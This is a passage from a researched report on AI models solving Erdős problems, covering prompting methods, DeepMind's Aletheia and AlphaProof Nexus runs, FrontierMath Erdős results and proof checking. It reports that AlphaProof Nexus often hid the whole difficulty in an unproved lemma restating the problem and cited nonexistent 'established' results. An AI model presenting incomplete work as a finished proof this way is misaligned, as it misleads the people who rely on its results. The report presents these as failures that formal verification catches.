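The "more or less" is still needed because people had to agree on which statement to prove, and that was the skilled part. Nothing in the record suggests that either AI system questioned the problem's wording. A person with no knowledge of number theory could have picked Problem 728 from a list and sent the follow-up prompt once the thread had agreed on a target. If Barreto had been working alone, he might well have stopped on 4 January with a correct proof of a statement that the others didn't accept as the problem.

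The abstract of Sothanaphan's *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* describes the problem as "fully resolved autonomously". This is true of the final argument but leaves out Tao's qualification.

Pomerance's papers are relevant to how original the solution was. GPT-5.2 Pro may have learned the method from his 2015 paper or others like it, as a graduate student might. The proof would then be less novel but no less autonomous, since most mathematicians spend most of their time applying known methods to new problems. This possibility makes Problem 728 weak evidence that the model could invent a method of its own.

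### Problem 729

Two related problems were solved within days. Problem 729 leaves out k! and concerns the fraction n!/(a! × b!) in its lowest terms. The question is whether there are infinitely many a, b and n, with a + b greater than n + C log n, for which the denominator has only small prime factors. "Small" means below a limit that may depend on C but not on n. For n = 8, a = 6 and b = 4, the fraction is 7/3, so the only prime factor of the denominator is 3.

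Barreto and a forum user called Leeham obtained a proof on 10 January with ChatGPT and Aristotle. The answer is yes, and the same kind of triple works as for Problem 728. Removing k! loses at most k/(p − 1) factors of p, or roughly C log m/(p − 1). A typical m has at least a fixed multiple of log m/log p spare carries. Since p − 1 grows much faster than log p, the spare carries make up for the loss for every prime above a threshold that depends only on C.

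The solution of Problem 401, a more precise version of 729, followed on 11 January. Sothanaphan calls both solutions autonomous, although he doesn't trace the prompts for them as he does for 728. He also shows that one theorem, a slightly stronger form of the one for Problem 728, yields all three results. Counting by problem number, as the wiki does, still gives three separate successes.

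## How did amateurs and professionals prompt the models?

Barreto and Price reached Problem 728 by trying many problems. They met in the summer of 2025 on an online chat server about AI. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, they began by giving the free version of ChatGPT open problems picked at random from the website. An AI researcher later gave each of them a ChatGPT Pro subscription, which includes OpenAI's strongest public models.

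Picking problems at random is reasonable when each attempt takes little effort and you can't tell which problems are easy. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports success rates of only 1 to 2 percent in a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems kept by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven. At 1 percent, somebody who tries 100 problems has about a 63 percent chance of solving at least one, and at 2 percent, about an 87 percent chance.

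### Hiding that a problem is open

The friends soon noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer. Barreto told Quanta Magazine that they got around this by "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is". This may help because models learn from human writing, where a question described as open is usually followed by a survey of partial results and rarely by a proof.

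One of Price's later prompts is public. In April 2026 he gave Problem 1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro, and a commenter copied the text of the prompt into an online discussion started by pr337h4m, *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*. Price's instructions were, in order:

1. Don't search the internet.
2. "This is a test to see how well you can craft" original and creative proofs, given a problem in "number theory and primitive sets".
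3. Provide "a full unconditional proof or disproof".
4. The statement of the problem.
5. Remember that the argument "may require non-trivial, creative and novel elements".

The prompt contains no mathematical ideas. Price didn't mention that the problem was open, and calling it a test suggests that somebody has the answer. The ban on searching also kept the model away from Bloom's website, where it would have seen the problem labelled as open. But Price didn't pretend that the problem was easy, and the last line of his prompt suggests that it was hard. Hiding that a problem is open may be more important than understating its difficulty, although one success is weak evidence.

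The model gave Price a proof after 80 minutes of reasoning. He wrote that another problem, 851, had taken more than 20 follow-up messages and perhaps 15 to 20 hours of reasoning time.

The exact wording may not have mattered much for Problem 1196. Arb Research ran GPT-5.4 Pro on it ten more times, again asking it not to search the internet. A mathematician reported in the comments under Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196* that, on a quick reading, eight of the ten runs produced a claimed full proof, mostly after about 40 minutes to an hour. If those claims are right, almost anyone with the same subscription could have got a proof, and Price's main contribution was to try this model on this problem first. To find out whether it helps not to tell the model that a problem is open, somebody would have to run the same problem many times with and without that information.

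Professionals use similar tricks. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes a prompt that OpenAI released along with a proof. OpenAI's staff told the model not to dismiss the problem just because it was unsolved, and to share the work among up to 64 copies running in parallel. They also told it to "spend at least 8 hours on this" before considering giving up. Sutherland said that most of the prompt was meant to make the model put in the effort. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University worked with Tao on AlphaEvolve. He told Quanta Magazine that the system did better when they added encouragement such as "You can do this", and that they don't know why.

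### Asking a fresh chat to find the mistakes

Once Price had an answer, he pasted it into a new chat and asked the model to check it. He repeated this until he had what looked like a workable solution. A new chat doesn't include the model's earlier reasoning, so the model is probably less likely to repeat the same mistake.

In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, Castelvecchi (2026) writes that Barreto and Price have ChatGPT look for its own errors and try again until it reports that the proof looks correct. He warns that models miss many errors and flag some that don't exist.

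One check isn't enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proofs are correct, and a check passes 95 percent of correct proofs and 20 percent of wrong ones. After one check, 19 correct proofs and 196 wrong ones remain, so only 9 percent of those left are correct. A second check raises this to 32 percent, and a third to 69 percent. In practice the improvement will be smaller, because a model that misses a subtle error once will often miss it again.

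None of this requires mathematical knowledge, so software can do it too. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) uses three prompts in which only the problem statement needs to change from one problem to the next. The first asks for a plan. The second asks for "a complete and rigorous proof, adapting your approach as needed". The third asks the model to "identify and resolve any errors or logical gaps" and then write out the full proof again. The first prompt did give one valuable hint, that the conjecture was false. Without it, one could attempt a proof and a disproof separately, which would take roughly twice as much computation.

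Barreto and Price were also the first to get a model to solve a problem from FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved research questions. Epoch AI then gave the same problem to several models through its own automated system, according to its *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 all solved it at least some of the time. Barreto and Price had found a problem that models could solve at the time, but their own prompting wasn't essential to solving it.

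### Somani and van Doorn

Neel Somani, a software engineer and former quantitative researcher in finance, wanted a baseline for how well models could solve open problems, according to *OpenAI GPT 5.2 cracks Erdős math problem in 15 minutes* (Çelebi, 2026). He gave Problem 397 to GPT-5.2, which produced a full solution after 15 minutes. He then used Harmonic's tool to formalize the proof and confirm that it was correct.

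But the problem was a poor baseline. Liu points out that it was a question from the 2012 test that China used to select its team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The model may have seen a solution in training, and in any case very good school students were expected to solve it in an exam. Somani had more success with Problem 281. Tao called GPT-5.2 Pro's proof of it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem.

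Van Doorn does much more of the mathematics himself than Price does. In 2024 he took six months off work to finish his own projects, partly because he expected AI to overtake him within a few years. He now says that the ideas in many of his recent papers came from AI. When a model gives him an idea, "I digest it, try to understand it, simplify it, and generalize it," he told Quanta Magazine. Price usually has to pass a proof on to somebody else at this stage. Van Doorn considers the models better at mathematics than he is, but says his final proofs are simpler, more general and easier to read than ChatGPT's.

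### Problem 848, step by step

Sawhney and Sellke's account of Problem 848, in the November 2025 report by Bubeck and colleagues, shows how a professional used GPT-5. The problem is to find the largest set of whole numbers from 1 to N such that ab + 1 has a repeated prime factor (is not square-free) for any a and b in the set, including when a = b.

One such set consists of the numbers that leave remainder 7 when divided by 25 (7, 32, 57 and so on). The product of any two of them is 1 less than a multiple of 25, so ab + 1 is divisible by 5². For example, 7 × 32 + 1 = 225 = 9 × 25. These numbers make up 4 percent of all whole numbers. Remainder 18 works equally well. Erdős asked whether any such set could be bigger when N is large.

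Van Doorn had already made a start in the comments on Bloom's website by looking only at the condition on a² + 1. The square of a prime can divide a² + 1 only if the prime is 1 more than a multiple of 4, such as 5, 13 or 17. For each such prime p, p² divides a² + 1 for a fraction 2/p² of all numbers a. Combining all these primes shows that the set can contain at most about 10.5 percent of the numbers up to N.

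Getting from 10.5 percent down to 4 required using the condition on pairs of different numbers. Sawhney asked GPT-5 Pro for ideas, in a prompt based on a comment by another visitor to the site, Stijn Cambie. He wrote that he suspected "there is a more effective way to run the inclusion–exclusion argument", which is the standard way of counting overlapping groups without counting anything twice. He told the model he thought the existing count was wasteful for numbers that met the conditions for both 5 and 13. He suggested a "stability-style analysis", which means showing that any set almost as large as the best one must closely resemble it. He ended with "Please attempt to develop a proof along these lines."

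GPT-5 Pro reasoned for 21 minutes. It summarized the known argument and then proposed the key idea: if even one number in the set leaves a remainder other than 7 or 18 when divided by 25, it greatly restricts all the others.

The number 70 is allowed by itself because 70² + 1 = 4,901 = 29 × 13². If 70 is in the set, then 7 can't be, because 7 × 70 + 1 = 491 is prime. But 32 can stay, because 32 × 70 + 1 = 2,241 is divisible by 3². In general, if b is unexpected and a leaves remainder 7 or 18 when divided by 25, then ab + 1 isn't divisible by 5², so a can stay only if the square of another prime divides ab + 1. This happens for at most about 37 percent of such a.

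The numbers with remainder 7 or 18 make up 8 percent of all numbers, and 37 percent of that is 2.9 percent. All the other numbers in the set have to meet van Doorn's condition using primes from 13 upwards, so they make up at most 2.5 percent of all numbers. A set with even one unexpected number can therefore contain at most about 5.5 percent of all numbers.

GPT-5 tried to lower the 5.5 percent limit to below 4 percent. It made numerous errors, but the idea was sound, and people quickly turned it into a complete proof. They first supposed that the unexpected number b is even. Then ab + 1 is odd, so 2² can't divide it, and the limit falls to about 3.8 percent. Since this is below 4 percent, the largest set can't contain an even unexpected number. They excluded the odd ones by checking further cases. Finally, they showed that mixing remainders 7 and 18 makes the set smaller. For instance, 7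 and 18 can't both belong, because 7 × 18 + 1 = 127 is prime.

Sawhney and Sellke describe GPT-5's idea as "sandwiched between two layers of human mathematics". Van Doorn, who might be called an amateur, contributed part of the first layer, so the professional's prompt depended on van Doorn's work.

### What a mathematician could add

Expertise probably mattered least for choosing a problem. Sawhney's hunch about Problem 339 was a good one, but Price told Scientific American that he "didn't know what the problem was" when he entered Problem 1196. His ignorance may even have helped. Tao said everyone who had worked on the problem had made "a slight wrong turn at move one". An expert who wrote a detailed prompt, as Sawhney did for Problem 848, might have led the model to make the same mistake.

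When an attempt fails, a mathematician can give the model much more guidance than an amateur can. Price can ask for another attempt or another check. Sawhney could tell GPT-5 which part of an argument was wasteful and what kind of method might improve it. Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, went further with a 1983 problem about an optimization algorithm, which wasn't one of Erdős's. ChatGPT kept giving him incorrect proofs, but he picked out the correct steps and put them into his next prompt, which only someone able to recognize correct steps could do. He proved a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later.

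Sawhney and Sellke also found that models often overlook "obvious" examples that show why a strategy can't work. They think this happens because mathematicians rarely write down why an approach fails, so the models have little to learn from. An expert who knows such an example can keep the model from working for hours on a hopeless approach.

GPT-5's attempt at a full proof for Problem 848 was wrong, but Sawhney and Sellke could see that its main idea was worth keeping. If Price had pasted the attempt into a fresh chat and asked whether it was correct, a good checker would have rejected it, and he might have moved on to another problem. Price relies partly on Barreto to spot promising answers. Barreto realized that the answer to Problem 1196 was special and alerted the experts.

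Sawhney worked with GPT-5 in 2025, while Price got his solution to Problem 1196 from a stronger model several months later, so their results don't show that Sawhney's method is simply better. As the models improved, they could solve more problems without anyone correcting them along the way, so being unable to correct them mattered less.

### Were they really amateurs?

The label "amateur" fits Price best. Castelvecchi writes that Price has no formal training in mathematics and has yet to attend university. Price left college early, but that doesn't necessarily mean he attended university, because he lives in England, where "college" often means a school for 16- to 18-year-olds.

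Barreto was in the second year of his mathematics degree. In April he said he would soon join OpenAI's AI for Science team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. Somani had done quantitative research for a living. Van Doorn was an amateur in the sense that nobody paid him to do mathematics, but he had most of a master's degree and had held his own against Tao on Problem 1102.

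This makes it a little easier to understand why most of the new results came from hobbyists and undergraduates, which surprised Bloom. Some of them knew a lot of mathematics, and the others could find people on the website who did. They also had time to try many problems, and could start again whenever a better model came out. The companies' stronger internal models were only a small advantage on problems that a public model could solve in an hour, but a bigger one on the unit distance problem.

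### Who joined in and who left

The early successes also attracted people who couldn't judge what they were posting. Bloom says many of the newcomers have little mathematical background and ask the AI to check its own work. The website now gets papers of 100 to 200 pages that, he says, no human has read or will read. Price's method can produce the same thing unless someone like Barreto finds a mathematician to look at the result.

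Some professionals have stepped back from the Erdős problems. Alon, of Princeton University, estimates that he has solved a few dozen of them, but he no longer tries. "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore," he told Quanta Magazine. He isn't against using AI, and expects that many, maybe most, good mathematicians will use it. Tao has also left the Erdős problems community, in his case to focus on getting work done.

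Other mathematicians have moved to the companies that build the models. Ryu took leave from his university to join OpenAI a few months after sharing his proof. In July 2026, on the day he received the Fields Medal, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto announced that he was joining OpenAI too. Alon thinks pay is only part of the attraction, because "maybe this is where the action now is".

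Van Doorn still has his day job and is still enjoying himself. He compares doing mathematics to playing the piano, which people do because they like it, even if a machine could play better. He used to struggle with problems alone in his room, but now people he met through the website write to ask if he wants to work on an idea with them.

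## What did people do when a laboratory ran AI over hundreds of problems?

Amateurs like Price worked through problems in batches and relied on other people to judge the answers, but Google DeepMind had the computing power to try every open problem at once and a team of mathematicians to grade the results. From 2 to 9 December 2025, its researchers ran Aletheia, an agent built on the model Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 problems then labeled open on Bloom's website. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, including the failures, which Tao had advised them to emphasize.

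### From 700 answers to 13

Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary mathematical English, and its built-in verifier checks them for errors. People took over once the verifier had discarded most of the answers.

| Step | Done by | Answers left |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt every problem | Aletheia | 700 |
| Discard answers that look wrong | Aletheia's verifier | 212 |
| Set aside ambiguous cases, such as open-ended questions | People | 200 |
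| Discard wrong answers | People | 63 |
| Discard answers that miss the intended question | People | 13 |
| Remove problems that somebody had already solved | People | 4 |

People graded 200 of the answers that the verifier passed and found that 137 (68.5 percent) were fundamentally flawed. The verifier still saved the team from reading the 488 answers it rejected. But because people didn't grade those, the study can't show how many correct proofs were among them.

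Most of the graders were not experts in the relevant areas. Their job was to narrow down the answers quickly, even if they misjudged some, and they left 27 candidates for a smaller group of specialists. When the specialists were sure that a proof was correct but unsure whether it was new, they asked experts outside the team.

Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 did not address the question Erdős had meant to ask, often because the wording allowed a trivial reading. Usually a term had more than one accepted meaning, and nobody had given Aletheia the definitions on Bloom's site. "Convolution", for example, can mean combining values at pairs of numbers with a given sum or at pairs with a given product. Sometimes the website or Erdős had made a mistake. Erdős stated Problem 75 correctly in two papers but misstated it in another, and the website had copied the misstated version.

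Barreto, one of the study's authors, wrote in an online discussion of it among Lean users that he had pushed for AI to translate the proofs into Lean (*DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem*; Asher, 2026). He said the team turned him down because checking the formal statements would have taken too much effort. Joseph Myers, another participant, thought that Lean could help separate the 137 flawed answers from the 63 correct ones, but could not show whether a correct answer proved anything interesting. Removing the flawed answers would have eliminated the largest group, but Feng and colleagues found that grading took less effort than working out whether a proof answered the intended question and whether somebody had already published it.

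### Four new solutions or five?

At one stage the team thought it had nine new solutions. Further searches and outside experts reduced that number before publication, and van Doorn reduced it again afterwards. He noticed that the part of Problem 935 Aletheia had solved was almost identical to a question in Problem 367. He had posted the same construction there on 20 November, less than two weeks before Aletheia's run began.

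The team searched Aletheia's logs and found that it had not opened that page. On 5 February 2026 the team moved Problem 935 from the new solutions to the rediscoveries, so the current totals are four new solutions and nine rediscoveries. The survey by Jiang and colleagues lists five and eight, which matches the count before that change.

The remaining four are Problems 652, 654, 1040 and 1051. For Problem 652, Aletheia applied a theorem János Pach and Micha Sharir published in 1998. It gave the wrong date and exponents for the theorem, and people corrected both. Problem 1040 has two parts, and Aletheia answered only the first correctly.

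Problem 654 is whether, given n points in the plane with no four on a circle, one of the points must have almost n different distances to the others. Aletheia showed that the answer is no by putting half the points on each of two perpendicular lines, in mirror-image pairs. From any point on one line, the two points in a pair on the other line are equally far away, so about a quarter of the distances are repeats. It spaced the points by powers of 2 on one line and powers of 3 on the other so that no four would lie on a circle. But in other papers Erdős had also forbidden three points on a line, which rules out this arrangement. Aletheia's answer to that version was wrong.

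Feng and colleagues say that none of the four solutions would make a research paper by itself, and that some are at the level of student exercises. They think the right expert could easily have solved any of them, except perhaps Problem 1051.

### Problem 1051

Erdős and Ronald Graham asked this question in 1980. Take whole numbers a₁ < a₂ < a₃ and so on, and add up

1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + 1/(a₃a₄) + …

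The total can be an ordinary fraction or whole number. For 1, 2, 3, 4, … it is 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … = 1. Erdős and Graham asked whether it must be irrational if the numbers grow so fast that, from some point on, aₙ is at least c^(2^n) for some fixed c greater than 1. The sequence 4, 16, 256, 65,536, …, where each number is the square of the one before, grows this fast.

Aletheia proved that the answer is yes. Removing the first few terms changes the total only by a fraction, so we can assume that every number is at least 2. Suppose that the total is a fraction p/q. Write Pₙ for the product of the first n numbers, and Rₙ for the part of the sum from 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁) onwards. The proof then has three steps:

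1. The remainder Rₙ can't be too small. Multiplying the whole sum by qPₙ gives the whole number pPₙ. Multiplying any of the first n − 1 terms by qPₙ also gives a whole number, because the denominator divides Pₙ. So qPₙRₙ is a whole number too. It is positive, so it is at least 1.
2. The sequence can't make very big jumps. Rₙ is at most 1.5/aₙ₊₁, so if aₙ₊₁ were bigger than 1.5qPₙ, then qPₙRₙ would be less than 1. This limit on jumps forces the growth to become regular. For large n, aₙ is roughly L^(2^n) for a single number L bigger than 1.
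3. Regular growth makes the remainder too small after all. Pₙ is roughly L^(2 × 2^n), while Rₙ is roughly 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁), or 1/L^(3 × 2^n). So qPₙRₙ is roughly q/L^(2^n), which shrinks towards zero and contradicts the first step.

For the sequence 4, 16, 256, …, P₅ is 2^62 and R₅ is about 1/2^96, so the denominator q would have to be at least about 2^34, or 17 billion. The next step raises this minimum to about 7 × 10^19. Since the minimum keeps growing, no fixed q can work.

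The second step is needed because the problem sets only a minimum rate of growth. Without this step, the sequence might alternate between slow growth and very large jumps, and the estimates in the third step would fail.

Feng and colleagues tentatively call the problem "slightly non-trivial" and of mild wider interest. Looking at the tail of a series is a classical idea, but they found no earlier human argument that Aletheia seemed to be copying.

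Five mathematicians graded the answer from the December run. Four accepted it, but the fifth rejected it because an important step relied on unspecified "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences". They argued about this and never agreed, so the team corrected a minor error in a proof from another run and published that instead. Barreto formalized the solution in Lean. People working with Aletheia and Gemini Deep Think later generalized it in a separate paper, which another AI system formalized, according to *LeanMarathon* (2026).

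### AlphaProof Nexus

Another Google DeepMind team used the approach Barreto had argued for. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran the AlphaProof Nexus system on all 353 statements of Erdős problems then available in Formal Conjectures, an open collection of research questions written in Lean.

The system starts with a Lean file containing the statement and `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, can edit only the marked parts of the file, so it cannot change the question. Lean checks each draft and returns error messages, and the model tries again. The full version can also pass smaller steps to AlphaProof, a system trained on competition mathematics, and it keeps a pool of unfinished proofs, which a cheaper model ranks to help choose which ones to develop. The team stopped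 work on any statement that had no proof after 3,000 rounds.

AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of the 353 statements, or 2.5 percent, for a few hundred dollars each. That price excludes the cost of the 344 failures. If each failure had cost $300, the whole run would have cost more than $100,000, or more than $11,000 per solution.

The team later tried a basic version, which had only Gemini and Lean's error messages, on the nine solved statements, and it solved all nine. So these solutions didn't require the pool of unfinished proofs, though the pool looks like an answer to Tao's complaint that models can't build on partial progress. The full version was two to five times cheaper on Problems 125 and 138 but cost roughly twice as much on most of the others. The team didn't try the basic version on the 344 failures, so it may have missed some solutions.

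The failures show why the team wanted Lean. The system often put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words, even when prompted not to. It also relied on "established" results that turned out not to exist. A hurried human grader might miss either error, but Lean won't accept a proof that still contains `sorry`, the placeholder for an unproved step.

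People still had to decide what the problems meant. Problem 125 is about numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, …) and numbers that use only those digits in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, …). The question is whether the sums of one number of each kind form a set with positive density. A set's density is the share of whole numbers up to N that belong to it, as N grows. If this share never settles on one value, the lower density is the smallest value it keeps coming close to, and the upper density is the largest.

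The original statement used only the word "density". AlphaProof Nexus found a proof for the reading in which the share must approach a limit. People then changed the statement to ask about lower density, and the system proved that the lower density is zero. Its proof uses powers of 3 that are close to powers of 4, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. Below 243, the largest number of the first kind is 121, and below 256, the largest of the second kind is 85. Their sum is 206, so no number from 207 to 242 is in the set. Similar gaps at larger and larger scales thin the set out.

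The answer to part of Problem 741 depends on which type of density is meant. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, AlphaProof Nexus disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version with lower density is still open. They also note that the nine solved statements come from only seven numbered problems. In their view, AlphaProof Nexus unambiguously settled Problems 26, 125, 152 and 846. It settled two of the three parts of Problem 12 and only a variant of Problem 138.

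After each success, experts on the team checked that the Lean statement matched the original question. One of them was Gergely Bérczi, a mathematician at Aarhus University. According to the university, he identified suitable problems for the system, validated its solutions and helped write readable versions of its proofs.

### Sixty-eight hard problems

For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He included only conjectures whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Neither Google DeepMind team had selected its Erdős problems for difficulty.

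Each model got one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, with no human guidance. It had Lean, mathematical software and a library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but no internet connection. It could prove or disprove the conjecture.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. It disproved Problem 74, about colouring infinite graphs, for $218, and proved Problem 126, about the prime factors of sums, for $247. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

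GPT-6 Astra's two solutions were probably not luck. Including the original test, it solved Problem 74 in all six attempts and Problem 126 in all four, each time for less than $300.

The exact score depends on the budget. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom calculated its spending using another model's prices, which turned out to be about half of GPT-6 Astra's. Failed attempts therefore cost more than $540. They later excluded any solution that had cost more than $300 at the real prices, which removed GPT-6 Astra's $405 disproof of Problem 1.

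Problem 1 dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also works, and its largest number is 7 rather than 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that no fixed fraction works.

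With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the 68 problems in all, including Problem 1. The computing cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original test. By late October, people and AI systems had solved 17 problems on the list, but that total counts all solutions, not just those found under the test's limits.

### Why the success rates can't be compared

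| | Aletheia | AlphaProof Nexus | FrontierMath Erdős (GPT-6 Astra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results published | January 2026 | May 2026 | September 2026 |
| Attempted | 700 problems with the open label | 353 Lean statements | 68 conjectures |
| Basis of selection | Everything open on the site | Whatever contributors had formalized | Bloom's view of interest and difficulty |
| Form of the proof | English | Lean | Lean |
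| Limit | One week for the whole run | 3,000 rounds per statement | One attempt, $300 and 72 hours |
| New solutions | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| Share of attempts | 0.6% | 2.5% | 2.9% |

The last row understates how much AI improved between May and September, because the problems had become much harder. Aletheia's 700 included many that hardly anyone had tried, while most of Bloom's 68 had received a lot of attention for decades. The easiest problems are also the first to stop being listed as open, so those left for a later run are harder.

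The standard of proof also changed. Graders accepted English proofs that needed small repairs, while a Lean proof has to be complete. A model with a correct argument can therefore fail FrontierMath Erdős if it can't write the argument in Lean within the budget. *h1* (2026) describes a later proof-writing system, which its developers tried on some of the statements AlphaProof Nexus had solved. Every attempt at Problem 125 ran into Lean's time limits.

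Even the counts of 4, 9 and 2 measure different things. Two of Aletheia's four new solutions answer only part of a problem, and AlphaProof Nexus's nine include variants and separate parts of the same problem. Counting all 13 of Aletheia's successes would raise its share to 1.9 percent, but Jiang and colleagues warn that this isn't a success rate for proofs. The 13 include solutions already in old papers, and nobody had established that all 700 problems were open.

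The success rates of 1 to 2 percent in the database kept by Ivanisvili and Seven also depend on what counts as success. The database's website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, gives attempts labels such as "incorrect", "trivial", "partial", "plausible", "known" and "accepted". Another label, "technicality", is for an answer that formally addresses the statement but misses the intended problem, as 50 of Aletheia's did. The Decoder notes that the successes cluster around easier problems.

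The five models on FrontierMath Erdős are the safest to compare, because they were tested on the same problems under nearly the same conditions. Even among them, a gap of two problems is small. To measure progress since December 2025, somebody would have to run the old and new systems on the same list of problems with the same budget.

### The jobs that stayed with people

In these runs, people selected the problems, stated them precisely, translated them into Lean or checked the translation, and worked out what the answers meant. None of the runs needed a person to suggest a step in a proof.

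Selecting problems is probably the easiest of these tasks to automate, if any open problem will do. *An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026) describes AutoMath, public software that searches for open problems, queues them and chooses which to attempt. But AutoMath doesn't replace Bloom's judgement of which solutions mathematicians would care about.

Contributors to Formal Conjectures had already written 50 of the 68 formal statements for FrontierMath Erdős, and an AI pipeline produced the other 18. Bloom checked that each of those 18 matched the meaning of its problem. Where a problem contained several possible questions, he also chose the one that best captured its spirit.

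Interpreting the answers may take longest. Lean had already verified the disproof of Problem 1 when Bloom tried to understand it. GPT-6 Astra had built its sets from a sequence of matrices, and Bloom rewrote the argument using lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural. He and Adamczewski also compared the repeated solutions. They think the six disproofs of Problem 74 contain three different arguments, but say they will need time to be sure. They regard Bloom's explanations on the website as placeholders until experts write full papers.

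### The unit distance problem and OpenAI's October collection

By May 2026 a model could also find a new idea for a famous problem. Erdős's square grid gives many pairs of points at the same distance because some numbers are sums of two squares in several ways. For example, 25 is both 3² + 4² and 0² + 5², so a point in the middle of a large grid has 12 others at distance 5. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns these distances into 1.

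OpenAI's internal model found much better arrangements. Liu reports that it used number fields, which extend the ordinary fractions with extra numbers such as √2, and a Golod–Shafarevich argument, which shows that certain towers of ever larger fields never end. The result contradicts the conjecture, because it means that for some fixed δ above 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1+δ) pairs one unit apart.

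*An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, so OpenAI had not needed a system built specially for mathematics, such as Aletheia. It is harder to judge how much OpenAI's staff guided the model. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a 2026 lecture in which Tao complained that evidence of this kind leaves the extent of human guidance unclear. FrontierMath Erdős is better evidence that a model can solve hard problems unaided, because its authors decided on the problems and the software in advance.

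In October OpenAI released a much larger collection of results from an internal model, covering many areas of mathematics. According to Jiang and colleagues, OpenAI staff posed about 4,000 problems, then selected outputs and grouped them into 372 families of related results. OpenAI says it used the same procedure for the vast majority of the results, with an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking compute per result. For most of them, the company doesn't seem to have needed a mathematician to guide the model through each problem, the way Sawhney had guided GPT-5 on Problem 848 a year earlier.

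The need for checking had not fallen in the same way. Liu counts 722 manuscripts, about half of them unverified at release. Jiang and colleagues count 719, probably because OpenAI had withdrawn three on 7 October after a sign error invalidated a construction that all three used.

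## Who checked that the proofs were correct?

Price could get a proof out of ChatGPT but couldn't tell whether it was right. To find out, people in his position could ask another model, post the proof on the problem's discussion page and hope an expert read it, or have an AI system translate it into Lean.

### Asking another model

Having an AI check a proof costs little and requires no mathematical knowledge from the person running it, and it filters out many bad proofs. Aletheia's built-in verifier rejected most of the system's 700 answers, but most of the answers it accepted were fundamentally flawed.

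Newer models still miss gaps in proofs. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), an algebra paper unconnected with Erdős, went through several independent AI reviews. None of them found the gaps in its arguments for two of the cases. On 31 July the author asked GPT-5.6 Sol to formalize the paper in Lean, and the gaps were found the next day. The model repaired them and had formalized almost the whole paper after eight days of continuous work. Formalizing a proof requires the model to write out steps that it can accept without checking when it only reads a plausible sentence.

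### Readers on the discussion page

Bloom's website has no referees, but anyone can read a proof posted under a problem and reply. Readers sometimes catch issues other than errors in the proof's logic. On Problem 728 they saw that a correct proof answered the wrong question, and on Problem 333 one of them knew of Erdős's own solution.

This kind of checking works only if somebody wants to read the proof. When van Doorn posted his argument for Problem 1102, Tao replied the same day. Nobody is likely to do that for the AI-generated papers of 100 to 200 pages that people now post. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that this is "a huge challenge now". If a proof has no replies, a visitor can't tell whether people read it and found no mistakes or nobody read it.

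Price had Barreto to find him willing mathematicians, who are probably getting scarcer as more people ask.

### A gap in the proof for Problem 650

Lean can catch a mistake before any person notices it. Problem 650 starts with m different whole numbers, the largest of which is L, and any stretch of the number line of length 2L. The aim is to match as many of the numbers as possible with a multiple of themselves inside the stretch, using no multiple twice. For m = 100, Erdős and others had shown that the guaranteed number of matches is between 10 and 20. Van Doorn, Li and Tang (2026) proved in *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* that this number is 2√m, rounded up, whenever m is at least 4, which gives exactly 20 for m = 100.

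GPT-5.4 Pro proposed the strategy, which is to cut the stretch in half and give each number a pair of its own multiples, one from each half, so that no two numbers get the same pair. If the pairs use u multiples from the left half and v from the right, there are only u × v possible pairs, so u × v must be at least 100, and u + v must then be at least 20. The same argument for every smaller group of the numbers, combined with a standard theorem about matchings, gives the result.

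In one special case, ChatGPT's rule for choosing the pairs could give two numbers the same pair. For example, suppose the numbers include 3, 6 and 15, and the stretch runs from 0 to 30. The proof reserves the midpoint, 15, for the number 15. The nearest multiples of 6 on either side of the midpoint are 12 and 18. With 15 taken, these are also the nearest multiples of 3, so 3 and 6 would get the same pair. The rule in the final proof gives 3 the pair 9 and 21 instead.

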